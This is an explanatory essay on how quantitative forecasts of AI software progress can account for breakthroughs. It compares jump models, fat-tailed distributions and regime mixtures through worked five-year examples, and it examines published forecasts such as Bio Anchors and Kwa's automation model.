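# Representing breakthrough risk in quantitative forecasts of AI software progress

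## Smooth trends, breakthroughs and the tails of a forecast

Quantitative forecasts of artificial intelligence estimate when AI systems will reach a given milestone, such as doing the work of a whole engineering team, and how probable each date is. Most extrapolate two trends. AI developers use more computing power ("compute") for training each year, and better software lets them get more out of each unit of compute. Forecasters usually draw the software trend as a smooth exponential, with the same percentage gain every year. But software progress comes from discoveries, and some are much bigger than others. A *breakthrough* is a single discovery that raises the efficiency or capability of AI far more than a typical improvement does. A smooth trend doesn't include a separate probability for a breakthrough. A forecaster who wants to include one can add random jumps to the trend, assign some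 probability to extreme rates of progress, or mix the trend with a scenario in which progress follows different rules.

### From a trend to a distribution of dates

*Algorithmic efficiency* measures how much less compute developers need to reach a fixed level of performance because of better software. If training a model to some standard took 100 units of compute last year and takes 25 this year, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, argues that much of the gain comes from better training data, so the name is a little loose. *Effective compute* is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a developer who triples both has nine times as much effective compute. On a logarithmic scale the gains add rather than multiply, which is why forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or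 factors of ten.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* turns these quantities into dates with a simple recipe. Its milestone is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did if people deployed it widely. The model supposes that some amount of effective compute would be enough to train such a system. Nobody knows the amount, so each run of the simulation draws one at random, along with growth rates for spending, hardware and software. The run then steps forward year by year until

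$$A_t \times I_t \times F_t > T$$

where $A_t$ is algorithmic efficiency, $I_t$ is the money spent on the training run, $F_t$ is the number of computing operations a dollar buys and $T$ is the threshold. After many runs, the share that have crossed the threshold by 2040 is the forecast probability of transformative AI by 2040. With the model's default settings, which date from 2023, the 10th percentile is 2025, the median is 2029 and the 90th percentile is 2084. The long late side probably owes something to the ceilings in the model. Spending and software both flatten as they approach their limits, so a run that misses the threshold early may wait for decades.

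Each run draws one rate of software progress, and software improves at that rate until it nears its ceiling. The rate is a base rate, averaging 0.55 OOMs a year, times a multiplier for how well progress in computer vision carries over to more general systems. In a typical run, it comes to roughly 0.37 OOMs (a factor of 2.3) a year. Because the rate is fixed, no run can include an unusually good or bad year, or a surprise discovery in 2031. The software part of the spread therefore reflects uncertainty about a constant rate and leaves out the risk of a surprise.

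Tom Davidson stated the assumption explicitly in his 2023 report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He models progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. In his framework, developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up existing methods, "not by discovering new algorithmic paradigms", and capability rises continuously with research effort. This makes the problem tractable, but the model has to treat every kind of software advance as a multiplier on compute.

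### Three kinds of uncertainty

A forecaster can be wrong about the rate of the trend, about random variation around it, or about whether the same process will continue.

The rate of algorithmic progress is itself very uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that algorithmic progress doubles effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is equivalent to a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The more recent best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress* is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

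Errors of this size can move a forecast by decades without any breakthrough. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report "Biological Anchors", the best-known early forecast based on effective compute, put the median date for AGI in the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, Cotra expected algorithmic efficiency to grow about 30% a year, when the true figure was nearer 200%. This and smaller errors in the same direction led her to predict that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew 10.7-fold. In Cotra's model, the chance of AGI by the retrospective's own median date was less than 10%. Marius Hobbhahn had already identified the weak point in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, which argued that the report should have used a distribution for the pace of algorithmic progress instead of a fixed number.

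Random variation is easier to study in older technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took cost records for 53 technologies, put themselves in the past and forecast each one forward. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift: a steady trend plus a yearly shock that never washes out. If a forecaster estimates the trend from $m$ yearly changes and looks $\tau$ years ahead, the expected squared error grows in proportion to

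$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from not knowing the trend's true rate. With ten years of data, shocks make up ten elevenths of the total at one year ahead, half at ten years and a third at twenty. So at long range the unknown rate matters more than the shocks, and adding ordinary noise to a smooth trend captures little of the uncertainty about the far future.

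Neither term covers a change in the process itself. Farmer and Lafond saw several such breaks in their data but did not model them explicitly because they judged them too small and rare to ruin the forecasts. That is decent evidence for extrapolation in general, though most of the 53 technologies are chemicals, energy sources and hardware, and none is AI software. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of Cotra's report, argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a different paradigm first, one that no efficiency multiplier could represent. Astral Codex Ten concludes that no such paradigm had appeared by 2026 and that deep learning instead succeeded sooner than Cotra expected. This supports measuring progress as a smooth trend so far, but it is much weaker evidence about the chance of a new paradigm over the next ten years.

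### Jumps and changes of slope

The standard model for rare events with no schedule is the *Poisson process*, in which events arrive independently at a given average rate. The chance of at least one event in $T$ years is

$$1 - \exp(-\text{rate} \times T)$$

Suppose breakthroughs arrive once every 20 years on average, a rate of 0.05 a year. The chance of at least one in the next four years is then 1 − exp(−0.2), or 18%. Over 20 years it is 63% and not 100%, because some 20-year stretches contain two or more breakthroughs and others contain none. If the rate is fixed, ten years without a breakthrough do not make one in the eleventh year any more likely, but they can lower a forecaster's estimate of the rate. Epoch AI applied the same reasoning to transformative AI in its Direct Approach model. Because training runs of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations had not produced transformative AI, it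 lowered the probability that this amount would suffice.

In a forecasting model, a *jump* represents a breakthrough as a sudden increase of a given size at a random time. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a study of historical technologies, measured jumps by comparing each new data point with what the past rate of progress would have predicted. This comparison matters because a jump of a given size saves less time when progress is already fast. A tenfold gain (1 OOM) equals two years of software progress if algorithmic efficiency normally rises 0.5 OOMs a year, but only one year if it normally rises 1 OOM a year.

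A *regime change* is a lasting change in the rate of progress, as opposed to a single jump in its level. If algorithmic efficiency grows by 0.5 OOMs a year, a jump of one OOM today puts it two years ahead of the original trend. The lead stays at two years because the growth rate is unchanged, so after ten years efficiency has risen 6 OOMs instead of 5. If instead there is no jump but growth rises to 0.75 OOMs a year, the lead after one year is only 0.25 OOMs. Efficiency matches the jump scenario after four years, and after ten it has risen 7.5 OOMs, which puts it five years ahead of the original trend.

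Whether the jump or the steeper slope matters more therefore depends on the distance to the milestone. If the milestone is 2 OOMs away, software reaches it in two years with the jump and in two years and eight months with the steeper slope. If it is 6 OOMs away, software takes ten years with the jump and eight with the steeper slope.

Real records seldom separate jumps cleanly from changes in growth rate. The Pyramid of Djoser, 62.5 metres tall, was a jump in the height of the world's tallest structure, but AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* interprets the jump as the start of a more basic change in the growth rate. That period of growth ended with the tallest pyramid, whose height nobody exceeded for nearly four thousand years.

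AI progress may have had a break in trend in 2024. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the length of task AI systems can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human, used to double about every 7 months but has doubled about every 3 months since 2024. Astral Codex Ten links the change to models that spend more compute on reasoning before they answer. The faster growth may not last, and the best guess in the post *METR time horizons now 10x year* was a slowdown in 2026–7. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tests for such changes by fitting several curves to the same data, including one constant trend, a trend that may break, and separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models, which allow the level and the slope to change together.

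### Fat tails and mixtures

A forecaster can also widen the distribution of possible rates instead of modelling individual events. A *fat-tailed distribution* gives extreme values much more probability than a normal distribution of similar central width. For example, a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom can be scaled so that its middle half covers the same range as that of a normal distribution. The chance of a value more than three of the normal distribution's standard deviations above the centre is then about 1.5% under the t distribution, compared with 0.13% under the normal.

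Farmer and Lafond's formula gives this Student t when the forecaster has only five yearly changes to learn from. Fat tails can therefore come from a short record alone, and Farmer and Lafond found little evidence in their forecast errors of tails heavier than a short record would produce. A fat-tailed prior on AI progress may reflect a lack of data rather than a belief in breakthroughs.

A *mixture* weights the distributions from several scenarios or models by their probabilities, and it can only spread probability over the things that differ between them. Cotra's forecast was a mixture. In Hobbhahn's summary, it gave 30% to an estimate based on a medium-sized planning horizon for neural networks, 10% to one based on the computation in all of evolution, and the rest to other guesses. These were guesses about how much compute AGI would need, and the pace of software stayed fixed within each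 one.

### What the median hides

The *early tail* is the probability that a milestone arrives much sooner than the median date, and the *late tail* is the probability that it arrives much later. Both can change a great deal while the median hardly moves. Suppose a smooth forecast centres on ten years from now, with a standard deviation of three years. It gives the milestone about a 0.4% chance of arriving within two years. A breakthrough scenario is then added with 5% weight, in which the milestone has an even chance of arriving within two years and is almost certain to arrive within nine. The median becomes about two and a half months earlier, while the two-year probability rises to 2.9%, more than seven times as high.

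Davidson's adjustment of his own results had a similar effect. His simulation estimated the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with a median of 2.9 years. He then changed the distribution by eye, mainly to allow for discontinuous progress that the model could not represent and for delays in training and deploying systems. The median stayed at about 3 years, so comparing medians alone would not reveal the change. But the chance of a transition within 0.3 years (less than four months) rose from 1% to 10%, and the 90th percentile rose from 12.5 years to 20. These are one person's rough judgements, which he called "massively in flux".

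The tail of a forecast can matter more for planning than the middle. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND researchers Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare AGI to a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001, events that governments prepare for because of the consequences, even if they think them unlikely. They also recommend monitoring that can detect discontinuities, since extrapolation alone will not detect them.

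Breakthroughs also affect the late tail, because the historical average may already include them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gain, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change of architecture, from the LSTM to the Transformer. If that is typical, extrapolating the average assumes that such changes will keep arriving at the historical rate. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, lists "no architectural breakthroughs" among the conditions under which progress would stall.

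### Takeoff and the returns to research

The *takeoff* question asks how fast progress runs once AI systems do AI research themselves. Better software then yields more or better artificial researchers, who write better software in turn, while the easy discoveries run out. The *returns to software research*, written $r$, weigh one effect against the other: $r$ is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* starts from a standard equation in growth economics:

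$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} E^{\lambda}, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

Here $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $E$ is research effort, $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, $\lambda$ describes how much extra effort adds at any one time, and $\theta$ is a constant. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, $E$ rises in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1, continues at a constant rate if $r$ equals 1, and slows if $r$ is below 1.

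Estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill obtained central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, with 90% intervals that, as Chan and colleagues report them, range from 0.38 to 3.2. Epoch AI's best data, from the chess engine Stockfish, gave 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The equation also leaves out the compute that experiments need, which could hold progress back even if $r$ is above 1. A forecaster who puts probability on both sides of 1 already has a mixture of two regimes, whether or not the model includes a breakthrough. Under full automation, the lead from a jump, measured in OOMs, grows over time if $r$ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below.

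## One five-year forecast calculated four ways

Jumps, fat tails and mixtures all raise the forecast probability of extreme progress, but by different amounts and with different side effects. The example below applies each to the same forecast. Its numbers are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and are not evidence of how likely fast progress is.

### The smooth baseline

Suppose a forecaster expects algorithmic efficiency to grow 0.5 OOMs a year, or about 3.2-fold. This round figure is fairly low, since Epoch AI's best guess is a factor of 10 a year, or 1 OOM. The forecaster gives the rate a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 OOMs a year. If the true rate holds for all five years, the five-year gain is normally distributed with a mean of 2.5 OOMs (a factor of about 316) and a standard deviation of 0.5 OOMs.

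A gain of at least 4 OOMs has a 0.13% chance, or about 1 in 740, because it is 1.5 OOMs, or three standard deviations, above the mean. If a milestone needs 4 OOMs of software progress and nothing else changes, the trend reaches it in eight years, and the chance that it arrives within five is also 0.13%.

### Adding jumps

Now let breakthroughs arrive as a Poisson process at a rate of 0.1 a year, and let each one add 1 OOM. The expected number in five years is 0.5, and the chance of exactly $n$ is

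$$P(n) = \frac{e^{-0.5}\, 0.5^n}{n!}$$

With $n$ jumps, the gain is still normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, but its mean rises by $n$. The total probability of reaching 4 OOMs is the sum, over all values of $n$, of the probability of $n$ jumps times the chance of reaching 4 OOMs with $n$ jumps. The table gives this total twice, once with the trend left at 0.5 OOMs a year and once with it lowered to 0.4.

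| Jumps in five years | Probability | Chance of 4 OOMs, trend 0.5 | Product | Chance of 4 OOMs, trend 0.4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.7% | 0.13% | 0.08% | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| 1 | 30.3% | 15.9% | 4.81% | 2.3% | 0.69% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 84.1% | 6.38% | 50.0% | 3.79% |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | 99.9% | 1.44% | 98.0% | 1.41% |
| Total | 100% | | 12.7% | | 5.9% |

With the trend at 0.5, adding jumps raises the chance of 4 OOMs from 0.13% to 12.7%. Half of the 12.7% comes from histories with exactly two jumps, although these make up less than 8% of all histories. One jump usually isn't enough to reach 4 OOMs, because it moves the centre of the distribution only to 3.5 OOMs.

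A smooth trend with ordinary noise and Poisson jumps is a *jump-diffusion*, a model that comes from finance. Merton (1976), in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, wanted to price options on shares that can leap in value on important news. The standard Black–Scholes formula assumed that prices move continuously, yet stock records contained far more outliers than its constant-variance model allowed. Merton therefore divided price changes into "normal" vibrations, which follow a continuous random walk, and "abnormal" ones, which arrive as a Poisson process:

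$$\frac{dS}{S} = (\alpha - \lambda k)\,dt + \sigma\,dZ + dq$$

Here $S$ is the share price, $\alpha$ is the expected return, $\sigma\,dZ$ is the ordinary noise and $dq$ is the jump. Jumps occur $\lambda$ times a year on average, and $k$ is the average proportional change in price when one occurs. To adapt the model to AI, a forecaster replaces the share price with algorithmic efficiency.

Merton's model doesn't fit software progress perfectly. Share prices jump in both directions, while a breakthrough only raises efficiency, so the software version has a long tail on one side. Merton's jumps also arrive at a constant average rate, whereas breakthroughs presumably arrive faster when more people or AI systems are looking for them.

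### Keeping the mean fixed

Adding jumps to an unchanged trend raises the expected five-year gain from 2.5 to 3.0 OOMs, so the 12.7% reflects both lumpier progress and faster average progress.

A *compensated jump* isolates the first claim. The forecaster subtracts the average amount that jumps add, their rate times their size (0.1 × 1 = 0.1 OOMs a year), from the smooth trend. This lowers the trend to 0.4 OOMs a year and keeps the expected gain at 2.5 OOMs. The chance of 4 OOMs is then 5.9%, less than half the uncompensated figure but 44 times the baseline.

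Compensation also makes slow progress more likely. Six in ten histories have no jump, so efficiency in them grows only at the reduced trend. The median five-year gain falls to about 2.37 OOMs, and the chance of a gain below 1.5 OOMs rises from 2.3% to 9.7%. With uncompensated jumps, it falls to 1.4% instead. A forecaster who thinks breakthroughs are part of normal progress should therefore move the late tail as well as the early one.

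"Keeping the mean fixed" can refer to efficiency or to its logarithm, and the choice matters a lot for large jumps. The example fixes the expected number of OOMs. In Merton's equation, the term $-\lambda k$ fixes the expected price, which makes sense for a share because investors earn returns in money. A tenfold jump raises efficiency by 900%, so $k$ is 9 and $\lambda k$ is a continuously compounded rate of 0.9 a year. This equals 0.39 OOMs a year, and subtracting it would cut the smooth trend from 0.5 to 0.11 OOMs a year.

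The median five-year gain would then be only 0.92 OOMs, and the chance of 4 OOMs would be 0.4%. Expected efficiency would still match the baseline, but only because a few histories with several tenfold jumps reach values large enough to dominate the average. Few people who say they expect "the same progress on average" mean this. Holding the logarithm fixed is the more natural choice for software, and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does the same in a model where ideas arrive faster as capability rises.

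### Counting past breakthroughs twice

Whether to compensate depends on where the 0.5 came from. If it is a historical average that already includes breakthroughs, adding jumps of the same kind counts them twice.

This is a practical problem for AI. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, made training 7.2 times as efficient, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Measured in logarithms, that is about 20% of the gains in its nine-year extrapolation. Removing a fifth from a trend of 0.5 OOMs a year leaves 0.4, which happens to match the compensated trend in the example.

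*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* points to a much larger correction. The Transformer accounts for a factor of 352 out of a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 72% on a logarithmic scale. Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between model size and training data, adds another factor of 3.7, which brings the combined share to 88%. If the same share applied to the example, removing both innovations would leave only 0.06 OOMs a year of the trend.

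The 88% warrants caution because, as Epoch AI notes, the experiments behind it trained the older models with less than 10<sup>17</sup> computing operations, and the result depends on extrapolating to about 10<sup>23</sup>. But both estimates imply that the historical trend contains at least one breakthrough, and they differ in how much progress would be left without it.

It would be better to directly measure the trend without breakthroughs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* attempted something close to this by dropping every Transformer from its data. The central estimate of the time for efficiency to double hardly changed, rising from 8.4 months to 8.8, which is weak evidence that the rest of the field was improving just as quickly. The smaller dataset was so noisy that the result was not statistically significant, so we can't determine from it how much to subtract.

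A breakthrough may also appear in the record as a gradual gain rather than a jump. In the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Developers kept increasing their training compute after 2017, so they kept getting more out of the same discovery. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how an observer can mistake these continuing gains from one old innovation for a steady supply of new ones. A forecaster who subtracts the breakthrough as one sudden jump therefore gets the timing of its gains wrong, and the smooth trend that remains also depends on compute continuing to grow.

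Forecasters can double-count the spread as well as the mean. Over five years, the jumps in the example add a variance of 0.1 × 5 × 1² = 0.5, twice the baseline's variance of 0.25. If a forecaster had estimated the baseline's spread from a long record containing such jumps, the estimate would have been much wider. Adding large, fairly frequent jumps to a narrow baseline only makes sense if the record didn't include such jumps or the forecaster expects something new.

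At a rate of 0.1 jumps a year, 37% of ten-year records would contain no jump. A forecaster working from one of those records would measure the smooth trend correctly, so the uncompensated calculation would be the right one to use.

The other justification is that the jumps represent a breakthrough larger than any in the record, such as a replacement for deep learning. The historical average cannot include the effect of a kind of event that has never happened, so there is nothing to subtract from the trend. In intermediate cases, the forecaster subtracts part of the jumps' average contribution. If the forecaster thinks half of it is already in the trend, the trend falls to 0.45 and the chance of 4 OOMs is 8.7%.

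### A fat-tailed distribution

Another option is to make no assumption about breakthroughs and replace the normal distribution with a Student t distribution that has three degrees of freedom and the same centre and scale. The middle half of the forecast hardly changes, running from 2.12 to 2.88 OOMs instead of 2.16 to 2.84. But the chance of exceeding 4 OOMs, which is three scale units above the centre, rises 21-fold to 2.9%.

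Farmer and Lafond give a reason to use this distribution for technology trends. If a forecaster knew how volatile a technology was, forecast errors divided by that volatility would follow a normal distribution. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate volatility from the same short record as the trend. If those few years happened to be calm, the estimate is too low and later errors look very large in those units. Dividing a normal error by an estimated volatility gives a Student t with $m - 1$ degrees of freedom, where $m$ is the number of yearly changes in the record.

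Three degrees of freedom therefore correspond to four yearly changes. This is about the shortest usable record, since with three changes the variance of the distribution is infinite. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts improved as they lengthened the record, up to the 16 yearly changes in their main comparison. Sixteen changes give 15 degrees of freedom, which would make the chance of 4 OOMs in the example about 0.45%. A fat tail that comes from a short record should therefore shrink as data accumulate. If the tail represents breakthroughs instead, ten more uneventful years need not reduce the probability as much.

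*How predictable is technological progress?* also tested whether the yearly shocks might be fat-tailed. In simulations, fat-tailed shocks increased forecast errors mostly at short horizons, because over longer periods the shocks partly cancel and their sum moves closer to a normal distribution. The example keeps its fat tails by applying the t distribution to the whole five-year gain, which in effect assumes that an extreme rate of progress persists for all five years.

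The t distribution was not designed to represent discoveries, and it has a flaw that the jump model avoids. Because it is symmetric, it makes an extreme slowdown as likely as an extreme acceleration. It puts 0.8% of the probability on negative progress, meaning that developers would need more compute in five years than they do today to reach the same performance, yet researchers seldom lose a good algorithm once they have it. The flaw has little effect on this estimate, since removing the negative part and rescaling the rest leaves the chance of 4 OOMs at 2.9%.

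Expected efficiency is also infinite under this distribution, because the tail on the logarithmic scale is too fat for the average to converge. Merton objected to modelling share prices with a related family of fat-tailed distributions partly for this reason. Probabilities and medians are unaffected, so a forecaster can still use the distribution to estimate dates, but not to calculate average efficiency.

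### A mixture of two regimes

In the last version the forecaster gives 90% to the original trend and 10% to a faster regime, in which the five-year gain has a mean of 5 OOMs and a standard deviation of 1. That is twice the old pace, with more uncertainty about it. The chance of at least 4 OOMs is

$$0.9 \times 0.13\% + 0.1 \times 84.1\% = 8.5\%$$

Nearly all of this probability comes from the second term, which is the weight on the fast regime multiplied by the chance of 4 OOMs within it. Halving the weight to 5% therefore roughly halves the answer, to 4.3%. This makes the mixture easy to understand and argue about, but the tail reflects little more than the forecaster's judgement about the weight.

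The mixture raises the expected gain to 2.75 OOMs, and lowering the main trend to 0.44 OOMs a year brings it back to 2.5. This compensation makes much less difference here because the main trend contributed very little to the chance of 4 OOMs, which only falls to 8.4%.

New evidence also affects mixtures and jump models differently. Suppose that the fast regime, if real, has already begun, and that both spreads come from uncertainty about a constant rate. If efficiency then rises by exactly 1 OOM in two years, in line with the old trend, the weight on the fast regime should fall from 10% to about 0.2%. Under the jump model with a known rate, two years without a jump do not change the odds of a later one. A forecaster who thinks the fast regime could begin at any time is closer to the jump model.

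Components that look different can still make similar errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared two standard rules for forecasting the cost of a technology, extrapolating over time and extrapolating over cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two rules missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Averaging forecasts like these adds little probability to outcomes that are unlikely under both, even though it may look cautious.

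### The results side by side

The table collects the results and adds a reference case: a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the compensated jump model.

| Method | Mean gain (OOMs) | Median gain (OOMs) | Below 1.5 OOMs | At least 4 OOMs | At least 5 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth trend | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.3% | 0.13% | 0.00003% |
| Uncompensated jumps | 3.0 | 2.87 | 1.4% | 12.7% | 2.5% |
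| Compensated jumps | 2.5 | 2.37 | 9.7% | 5.9% | 0.98% |
| Normal, same mean and variance | 2.5 | 2.5 | 12.4% | 4.2% | 0.19% |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.0% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Mixture of two regimes | 2.75 | 2.57 | 2.0% | 8.5% | 5.0% |

Compensated jumps, the wider normal and the Student t all have a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.75, so they differ only in shape. Shape makes a modest difference to the probability of exceeding 4 OOMs, which is 4.2% under the wider normal and 5.9% under the jumps. Most of the increase over the baseline therefore comes from extra variance, which a forecaster could add by widening the error bars.

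That stops working further out. At 5 OOMs the jump model gives five times the probability of the wider normal, and at 6 OOMs it gives more than forty times (0.12% against 0.003%). At 6 OOMs the Student t gives a higher probability than the jump model, 0.30%, because many jumps in five years are very improbable, while the tail of this t distribution shrinks only with the cube of the distance from the centre. Merton found a similar limit in option pricing. Sellers who hedged with the continuous formula would profit steadily in quiet periods and lose heavily when the price jumped, and in general no single variance in the formula could prevent this.

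All of these comparisons start from a baseline that is narrower than the real uncertainty. Epoch AI's 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold a year is 0.3 to 1.7 OOMs a year, or 1.5 to 8.5 OOMs over five years if the rate stays constant. If the baseline in the example had a standard deviation of 1.5 OOMs instead of 0.5, it would give a 15.9% chance of reaching 4 OOMs without breakthroughs, and compensated jumps would raise that only to 18.1%. The 44-fold increase in the original example depends on the forecaster being very sure of the trend. A forecaster who is unsure of it has already given probability to many of the same outcomes, for a different reason.

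### Growth rate or doubling time

The baseline put a normal distribution on the growth rate. Researchers often report the doubling time instead, the time that efficiency takes to double. For a rate of $g$ OOMs a year, the doubling time in months is

$$D = \frac{12 \log_{10} 2}{g} \approx \frac{3.61}{g}$$

so 0.5 OOMs a year is a doubling time of 7.2 months. The two numbers carry the same information, but a normal distribution on one is a very different forecast from a normal distribution on the other.

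Each two-month cut in doubling time raises the rate of progress by more than the one before. Going from 8 months to 6 raises the rate from 0.45 to 0.60 OOMs a year, going from 4 to 2 raises it from 0.90 to 1.81, and the rate grows without limit as the doubling time approaches zero. A normal distribution over doubling time has some density just above zero, so it always gives some probability to absurdly fast progress. The chance that the gain exceeds a large number $x$ then falls only in proportion to $1/x$, which is an even fatter tail than that of the Student t above, and the expected number of OOMs has no finite value.

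The next table compares three priors centred on the same pace. The standard deviation is 20% of the central value in the first column of results, as in the baseline, and 50% in the other two. The middle row uses a lognormal distribution, so the natural logarithm of the rate is normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.5 instead of 20% and 50%.

| Prior | At least 4 OOMs in five years, 20% width | At least 4 OOMs, 50% width | At least 10 OOMs, 50% width |
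|---|---|---|---|
| Normal on the growth rate | 0.13% | 11.5% | less than 1 in a billion |
| Lognormal on either | 0.9% | 17.4% | 0.28% |
| Normal on the doubling time | 3.0% | 20.4% | 4.4% |

Even with the narrow prior, putting the normal distribution on the doubling time instead of the rate raises the chance of 4 OOMs from 0.13% to 3.0%. That is about the same effect as switching to the Student t, and a forecaster could produce it by accident. With the wider prior, the doubling-time version gives a 4.4% chance that efficiency improves ten-billion-fold in five years.

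Another problem is that both normal priors, at 50% width, put 2.3% of their probability below zero. A slightly negative growth rate means that efficiency falls slightly, which is unlikely but easy to interpret. Doubling times just above and just below zero, however, describe opposite extremes, because a slightly negative doubling time means that efficiency collapses almost instantly. A lognormal prior avoids negative values and gives the same forecast whether the forecaster applies it to the rate or to the doubling time, because the reciprocal of a lognormal quantity is also lognormal. However, it rules out complete stagnation, and its fast tail is still much fatter than that of a normal distribution on the rate.

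The same problem appears in published estimates. When *Algorithmic progress in language models* dropped the Transformers from its data, the 95% interval for the doubling time ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. Read literally, this range includes a doubling time of zero, which means infinitely fast progress. It excludes every growth rate between a decline of 0.12 OOMs a year and a rise of 0.10, because those rates correspond to doubling times further from zero than the ends of the interval. The excluded rates include zero growth, even though the data are too weak to show any progress. The interval for the main estimate stays well away from zero, so converting it to a growth rate doesn't cause this problem.

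## The METR and Forethought forecasts, which have no breakthrough term

Two recent forecasts of automated AI research use smooth trends, with no jumps and no separate scenario for a breakthrough. Thomas Kwa's model, which METR published in February 2026, covers the years before AI can do nearly all of the research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates what happens afterwards. Both models are simple enough that a reader can work out how their assumptions affect the tails of their forecasts.

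### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa forecasts when AI will be able to do 99% of the work of AI research and development. His model simplifies the AI Futures Model, cutting its 33 parameters to eight. One equation describes how algorithmic efficiency, $S$, improves:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}$$

Here $L$ is human research labour, $C$ is compute and $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Humans work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so once AI does half of all research tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ determine how much extra labour and compute add, and $\beta$ again describes how quickly improvements get harder to find.

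The other equation converts effective compute, $CS$, into automation:

$$f = \sigma\big(v\,[\ln(CS) - \ln E]\big)$$

$\sigma$ is the logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1. $E$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the research tasks, and $v$ is the speed of automation. Effective compute must grow by a factor of $e^{1/v}$ to take automation from 50% to 73%. The equations form a loop. More automation frees human labour for the remaining tasks, which speeds up software progress and leads to more automation.

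Each run draws its uncertain parameters independently from triangular distributions, which peak at one value and fall in a straight line to zero at each end of their range. Kwa describes the inputs as educated guesses based on other models and on asking around.

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency in January 2026 | 5x a year, fixed |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 ($f$) | 25% to 50% |
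| Slowness of automation ($1/v$) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Difficulty of further improvements ($\beta$) | 0.3 to 1 |
| Labour's share of the exponents, $\alpha/(\alpha+\zeta)$ | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Sum of the exponents, $\alpha+\zeta$ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Human labour ($L$) | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute ($C$) | grows 2.6x a year until 2029, then slows from 2x in 2030 to 1.25x in 2058 |

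Kwa gives the median date for 99% automation as late 2032 in his summary and mid-2032 in his list of observations. With every parameter at the middle of its range, the equations reach 99% around the end of 2032. By 2035, most runs have at least a thousandfold gain in algorithmic efficiency and 300 to 3,000 times today's research output.

The date depends most on $\beta$ and $1/v$. Setting $\beta$ to 0.9, near the top of its range, moves the median only to 2034. The median reaches 2036 only when $1/v$ exceeds 3.6, meaning AI developers need 37 times as much effective compute to go from 50% to 73% automation. Kwa concludes that dates after 2036 require high values of both $\beta$ and $1/v$. Labour's share has little effect because labour and compute both grow quickly, labour through automation and compute through spending.

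### What a jump would do in Kwa's model

The starting rate is fixed at 5x a year (0.7 OOMs) rather than drawn from a distribution, although Kwa names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two key uncertainties about timelines. Epoch AI's 80% interval for the same quantity runs from 2x to 50x. The starting rate matters less in this model than in a constant-rate forecast. With the other parameters at the middle of their ranges, starting at 2x a year delays 99% automation by about a year, and starting at 50x brings it forward by about a year.

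The term $S^{1-\beta}$ causes this. Dividing the first equation by $S$ gives a growth rate proportional to $S^{-\beta}$, so rapid progress makes the next improvements harder to find. Growth then gradually returns towards a pace that depends on $\beta$ and on how fast labour and compute are growing.

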